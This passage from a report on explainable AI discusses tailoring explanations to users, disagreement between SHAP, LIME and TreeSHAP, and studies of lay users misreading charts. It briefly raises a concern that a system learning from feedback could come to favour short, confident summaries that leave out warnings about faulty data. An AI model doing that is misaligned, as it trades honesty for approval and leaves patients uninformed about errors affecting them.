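A language model may also misjudge whom it is writing for. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, had GPT-4o estimate a user's expertise from a single question, five times for each question. With a simple instruction, agreement between attempts was 41 for one set of questions and 31 for another, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect. The model also answered "unknown" in 83% of attempts on the second set. This was arguably the most sensible answer, because a question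 gives little information about the person asking it, and anyone can paste in technical language they don't understand.

Cao and Huang's remedy is a system that asks the user targeted questions before answering. An average of 1.2 rounds of questions nearly tripled the accuracy of its estimates. The system learned what to ask from simulated users, so real patients might give less helpful replies. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) casts doubt on tailoring explanations to traits such as age and personality, so these are not an easy substitute for asking.

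How accurate a profile must be depends on how much harm a wrong one does. Suppose that, compared with a general version, a tailored explanation helps correctly profiled readers get five more questions right out of 100, but makes wrongly profiled readers get ten fewer right. Tailoring then raises the average only if more than two-thirds of the profiles are right. The losses would also fall on people who don't fit the categories, such as a patient with no medical training who has managed her diabetes for 20 years.

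The same person can need different amounts of explanation for different concepts on the same screen. A nurse may want no help with blood glucose but a good deal with SHAP, and after six months she may know SHAP well too. Cappuccio and colleagues point out that there is no typical user and that one person's requirements can change over time. *ExPerT* (2026) estimates expertise afresh for each question from the user's wording and typing behaviour. This should keep up with learning better than a fixed role can, but slow typing can also result from arthritis or an interruption.

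*PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) combines a user's role with their feedback. The system turns SHAP values and counterfactuals about diabetes or loans into text. It starts from a role such as patient or clinician and keeps four scores between 0 and 1, for technical language, length, depth and practical advice. Each comment from the user can move a score by up to 0.2, so going from 0.2 to 0.8 takes at least three comments. Once the user is satisfied, the system saves the scores for later sessions. A patient who asked for very simple explanations could therefore still be getting them months later, when she knows much more about her condition, unless she asks for a change.

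### Simple versions that leave out faults in the data

Simplifying an explanation can also remove something the reader needs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model may leave things out when it puts a faithful explanation into words. PONTE guards against some of this by rejecting any text that gets a number wrong or omits a feature that a counterfactual changes.

These checks compare the text with an explanation of the model, so they cannot detect a fault in the training data. In the earlier example with four false zeros, a patient's version reading "Your glucose adds 20 percentage points to your risk" would pass because it matches the SHAP value. The data scientist's version might include a chart with a tall bar at zero, which could reveal the fault. The patient would then know least about the fault, although it affects how she understands her own health. If one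 of the false zeros is in her record, she may be the only person who remembers that nobody took the measurement.

Learning from feedback could make this worse, because people may reject explanations with awkward warnings and accept short, confident ones. A system like COMPASS, which tries to maximise acceptance, would then learn to choose summaries, which can easily omit a warning about missing data.

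One solution is to tailor the wording, order and amount of detail but keep the same list of required facts in every version. Vineis and colleagues' check for missing features could enforce this list if the clinic added known data faults to it. The patient's text might then include, "Some missing glucose readings were recorded as zero when we built this tool, so your score may be misleading." Rajhans suggests a similarly short warning for security analysts, "Training data did not include this device type", which doesn't need to be simplified for any reader.

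Researchers could test this by giving patients the same simple explanation with and without the warning, for some scores that the fault distorts and others that it doesn't. They could then see whether the warning leads patients to ask for a check on the distorted scores or just makes them distrust every score.

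## Explanations that conflict or are read too broadly

When a screen shows several explanations to any group of users, the explanations may conflict, and readers may draw conclusions that none of the explanations supports.

Conflict is common even among explanations of the same kind. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools such as SHAP and LIME at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They did not mean that the numbers differed, since nearly all of them thought numbers from different methods were not comparable. They meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave a feature opposite signs. Krishna and colleagues measure the first kind of disagreement by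 the share of the top *k* features that two explanations *A* and *B* have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

If SHAP's top three features are glucose, BMI and age, and LIME's are glucose, BMI and insulin, the agreement is 2/3. The researchers showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

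### Four explanations of a fishing vessel's movements

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2026), in *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations*, designed a display that shows such conflicts. Their model, a random forest of 100 trees with an accuracy of 97%, classifies sections of a fishing vessel's track as forward movement, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring. It uses nine features describing the vessel's speed, the shape of its track and its distance from port. The researchers followed every branch of every tree and tidied the results, which left 9,515 rules, too many for anyone to read.

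Each row in the display is a feature, divided into ten ranges from low values to high. A red cell means that values in that range push the prediction towards the chosen class, and a blue cell means they push it away. The square inside a cell is larger when more rules for that class cover the range. Users can put three versions of this grid side by side, coloured by TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME. TreeSHAP calculates SHAP values from the structure of the trees, while KernelSHAP estimates them by sampling. The researchers call the combination of rules and feature scores hybrid, although both are model-centric.

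All four explanations linked high speed to forward movement. They conflicted over curvature, which is low when a vessel travels in a straight line. Low curvature was evidence against forward movement in TreeSHAP, but evidence for it in KernelSHAP, LIME and the rules. The researchers agree with the last three, because a vessel that is heading somewhere usually goes straight.

This justifies investigating TreeSHAP's result but not rejecting it. An explanation of a model is correct if it describes what the model does. If this model had learned something odd about straight tracks, an accurate explanation would look implausible, and discarding it would hide the fault. The paper suggests giving less weight to a method that keeps conflicting with the other methods and with expert knowledge, but that could also hide faults in the model. The three-to-one majority is not strong evidence either, because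 KernelSHAP and LIME both run the model on artificially altered records and may share the same errors.

### Two correct calculations with opposite signs

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues attribute the conflicts mainly to the difference between TreeSHAP's exact calculation and LIME's simple local model. This difference does not explain why KernelSHAP, which also estimates SHAP values, matched LIME's result on curvature.

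*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a difference between KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP that might explain it. KernelSHAP normally fills in unknown features from reference records, as if the features were independent. TreeSHAP can do the same, or it can use the proportions of training records that went down each branch of a tree, which partly accounts for how features depend on one another. The vessel paper does not specify which version of TreeSHAP it used.

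An invented example shows how much this can matter. A single tree trained on 20 tracks splits them by speed and then by shape. The table gives each group's predicted chance of forward movement and its number of training tracks.

| | Straight track | Turning track |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast vessel** | 100% (9 tracks) | 60% (1 track) |
| **Slow vessel** | 0% (1 track) | 40% (9 tracks) |

For a fast vessel on a straight track, with two features, SHAP averages the effect of learning that the track is straight before the speed is known and the effect of learning it afterwards. When neither feature is known, the average prediction is 66%. Half the vessels are fast, so learning only that the track is straight gives a prediction of 50%, midway between 100% and 0%. This is a fall of 16 points in both versions.

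The versions differ when the speed is already known. Nine of the ten fast vessels went straight, so the branch proportions give 96% for a fast vessel, and learning that the track is straight adds 4 points. The reference records include all 20 tracks, half of them turning, so they give 80%, and learning that the track is straight adds 20 points. The contributions of the straight track are therefore

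branch proportions: (−16 + 4) / 2 = −6 points

reference records: (−16 + 20) / 2 = +2 points.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure slightly different things. Neither shows that the prediction would fall from 100% to 60% if this vessel began to turn, but the table does.

Something similar could have caused the conflict over curvature, though so could sampling error in KernelSHAP. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output, then that they use the same reference and treat unknown features in the same way. The next step is to rerun any method that relies on sampling with more samples. A conflict is a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these steps.

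According to *GRANITE* (2026), methods disagree mainly because they handle feature interactions and correlated features differently. In the vessel example, speed and straightness interact, because a straight track has opposite effects at different speeds, and they are correlated, because fast vessels usually go straight. To reduce the disagreement, *GRANITE* divides the data into regions where these problems are smaller and explains each region separately. Among the ten fast vessels alone, both versions give the straight track a contribution of +4.

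### What the vessel display has shown so far

The display lets an expert find the conflict over curvature without comparing separate charts by hand. It also showed that the methods agreed more where the scores were large. This is partly because a small error can change the sign of a score near zero, but the pattern still helps experts see which scores to treat with caution.

The paper illustrates the display with this one case and includes no user study, so it has no evidence on whether people who see the conflicts find more faults in a model or make better decisions.

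A follow-up by Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, adds cases on credit and weather, and interviews with three experts. Each expert had one session and no other display to compare with. All three agreed that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction. The weather-data expert, who knew less about XAI than the two visualisation experts, found it harder to relate the rules to the feature scores.

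The follow-up also warns that a large square does not mean a large effect. A condition deep inside many trees can appear in many rules while affecting few cases. Some apparent conflicts between rules and scores may therefore arise because one counts rules and the other measures changes in the prediction. Even when four methods agree, the model they explain may be wrong or unfair.

### Importance mistaken for advice

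People can also misread a single, correct explanation by drawing a conclusion that it does not support. Suppose a linear model lowers a patient's diabetes risk by 10 percentage points for each extra level of physical activity. A patient who is one level below average gets a contribution of

−10 × (−1) = +10 points.

She might read "physical activity: +10" as a sign that exercise is bad for her, although more exercise would lower her score. The +10 is based on how her current level of activity compares with the average, and does not directly show the effect of changing it.

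With complicated models, even a careful reader can't tell from a feature's contribution how changing that feature would affect the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a class of methods that includes SHAP. A positive contribution does not in general mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction, and a contribution of zero does not mean that changing the feature would have no effect. For sufficiently flexible models, such as most neural networks, someone who relies only on these scores may do no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again, as a what-if control does.

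### What people infer from missing information

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people notice that an explanation lacks the information they want. Most of the 200 participants, recruited in the United Kingdom, knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four explanations of either a decision tree or a logistic regression model that predicted disease risk from seven measurements. For each explanation, they judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them.

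For example, a global feature-importance chart shows how much the model relies on BMI and insulin, but not whether higher values would increase the predicted risk. The correct response to a statement that higher values would increase the risk is therefore "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the statement | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of predictions for different values of two features | 85% | about 24% |
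| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model's equation or tree | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are this report's own calculations from the published regression results. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. For three of the explanations, people did worse than that on the second kind of statement, so they were evidently drawing conclusions, not just guessing.

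The researchers conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misinterpret, but their evidence is mixed. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than the two charts and misled fewer people. The model's equation or tree was as hard to understand as the counterfactuals, but did not differ significantly from the charts in how often it misled people. The researchers also asked different questions about each explanation, so some of the differences may come from the wording of the questions.

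More worryingly, among people who saw feature importance, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. A designer who relied on confidence ratings would therefore give more weight to people who had misread the chart.

### A dashboard and a chatbot that did not correct mistakes

An obvious way to supply information missing from one chart is to add another beside it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tried this in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The scenario was a request for a higher credit-card limit, which a neural network scored from 0 to 100. Participants saw local SHAP values, a counterfactual and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one person would change if one feature varied and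 the others stayed the same.

Participants first saw the explanations one at a time. They generally read each chart correctly, but read too much into it when the interviewer asked for something it did not show. Four people used SHAP values to say how changing a feature would affect the score. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine tried to rank features by the shape or steepness of the ICE curves.

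The researchers then showed all three explanations on one dashboard, which contained the answers to all the questions. Participants often kept using the explanation they liked best and treated the others as confirmation. One participant had ranked the features from the ICE curves and took a similar SHAP ranking as proof that ICE curves could be read this way. Others disregarded charts that didn't fit what they already believed.

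Finally, participants used a chatbot that matched each question to a suitable explanation. They got relevant information more easily, but many kept their earlier misreading of the first chart because the chatbot did not tell them what was wrong with it.

These interviews show that extra explanations can fail to correct a mistake. But everyone had interpreted each chart alone before seeing the charts together, so the interviews do not show that a dashboard causes mistakes or fails to prevent them. Someone who saw all three charts from the start might have interpreted them differently.

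### How Explanation Navigator responds to a question

Xuan and colleagues designed Explanation Navigator to address both the original misreading and the missing information. It first shows one explanation and a chat panel. For each type of explanation, the system stores notes on its purpose, how the software generates it, and which conclusions it cannot support.

When the user asks a question, a language model infers what they want to know and compares this with the notes for the chart on screen. If the chart contains the answer, the system explains it. If not, the system explains why the chart can't answer the question, then runs another explanation method that can, keeping the first chart visible.

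For instance, a user looking at ICE curves might ask which feature mattered most. The system would explain that each curve shows how the score changes as one feature varies, and does not measure how much that feature contributed to the current score. It would then add a SHAP chart.

The system infers possible misunderstandings from users' questions, so it can't detect one that a user doesn't express. For example, it wouldn't correct a patient who silently concludes that exercise increases her risk. The language model also sometimes chooses the wrong explanation. It chose the right tool for 83 of 100 questions sampled from the experiment.

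### Six conditions and a test without the assistant

The online experiment had 316 participants, most with limited knowledge of AI. Half saw local feature importance and half saw ICE curves. Each half had three groups, for six conditions in total. One group had only the chart and a short description, a second also had a chatbot that explained the chart's limits, and a third had the full Navigator, which could add another explanation.

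Everyone studied the explanations for two applicants. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each. The researchers then took the chatbot away and tested everyone on two new applicants, using the original type of chart. The chart contained the answers to four of the ten test questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Chart only | Chart and its limits | Full Navigator |
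|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| ICE, answerable questions (calculated here) | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16% | 34% | 61% |

Explaining the chart's limits helped participants recognise unanswerable questions, and adding a second explanation helped significantly more. The assistant was no longer there, so participants must have learned something about the charts that lasted at least a few minutes. But even with the full Navigator, they misjudged more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

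The calculated row comes from the published overall scores for ICE. It suggests that explaining only the limits may have made some people too cautious, so they answered "cannot tell" when the chart contained the answer. This is uncertain, partly because the published overall scores for feature importance do not match their components.

The comparison with the chart alone favours both chatbots. People without a chatbot finished the study in about 10 minutes on average, against about 16 for the others, so they had less practice. The instructions also told chatbot users to find out what the chart could and could not show, and gave examples of questions to ask. This may have prepared them for a test in which "cannot tell" was usually the correct answer. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since their users had the same instructions, asked about the same number of questions and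 took about the same time. This comparison supports adding a second explanation after explaining the limits of the first.

The test measured whether people knew the limits of a chart, not whether they could choose a sensible way to improve an applicant's score, which a rejected applicant would probably care about most.

### Showing everything or adding a second explanation

The experiment did not compare the Navigator with a dashboard that showed all the explanations from the start, or with a chatbot that added a second explanation without describing the limits of the first. The researchers left the chatbot out because it had not reliably corrected mistakes in the interviews, but nine interviews are weak evidence against it. A simpler alternative would be a dashboard with a short note under each chart, such as "These bars do not show what would happen if you changed something."

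For lay users who start with one chart, the evidence favours adding a second when their question requires it and explaining why the first is not enough. It does not establish that this is better than a well-labelled dashboard, although Barbu and colleagues' small study offers some indirect support. In that study, dashboard users read the whole-model chart when asked about one patient.

Waiting for users to ask questions has a serious drawback when explanations conflict, because a user who sees only TreeSHAP's result for curvature has no reason to ask whether KernelSHAP disagrees. The case for a side-by-side display is therefore stronger for developers and other specialists who are checking a model. In EXMOS too, the healthcare workers who improved the model most often had all their panels on one screen, though they did not understand the model significantly better.

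The same approach could connect data-centric and model-centric explanations, although both starting charts in the Navigator experiment were model-centric. If a nurse looking at a SHAP chart asks whether a patient's glucose is high, the system could explain that the bar compares the patient with an average, then add the distribution of measured values. If she starts with the distribution and asks how much the patient's glucose raises the predicted risk, the system could add the SHAP chart. It should still show warnings about known faults in the data from the start.
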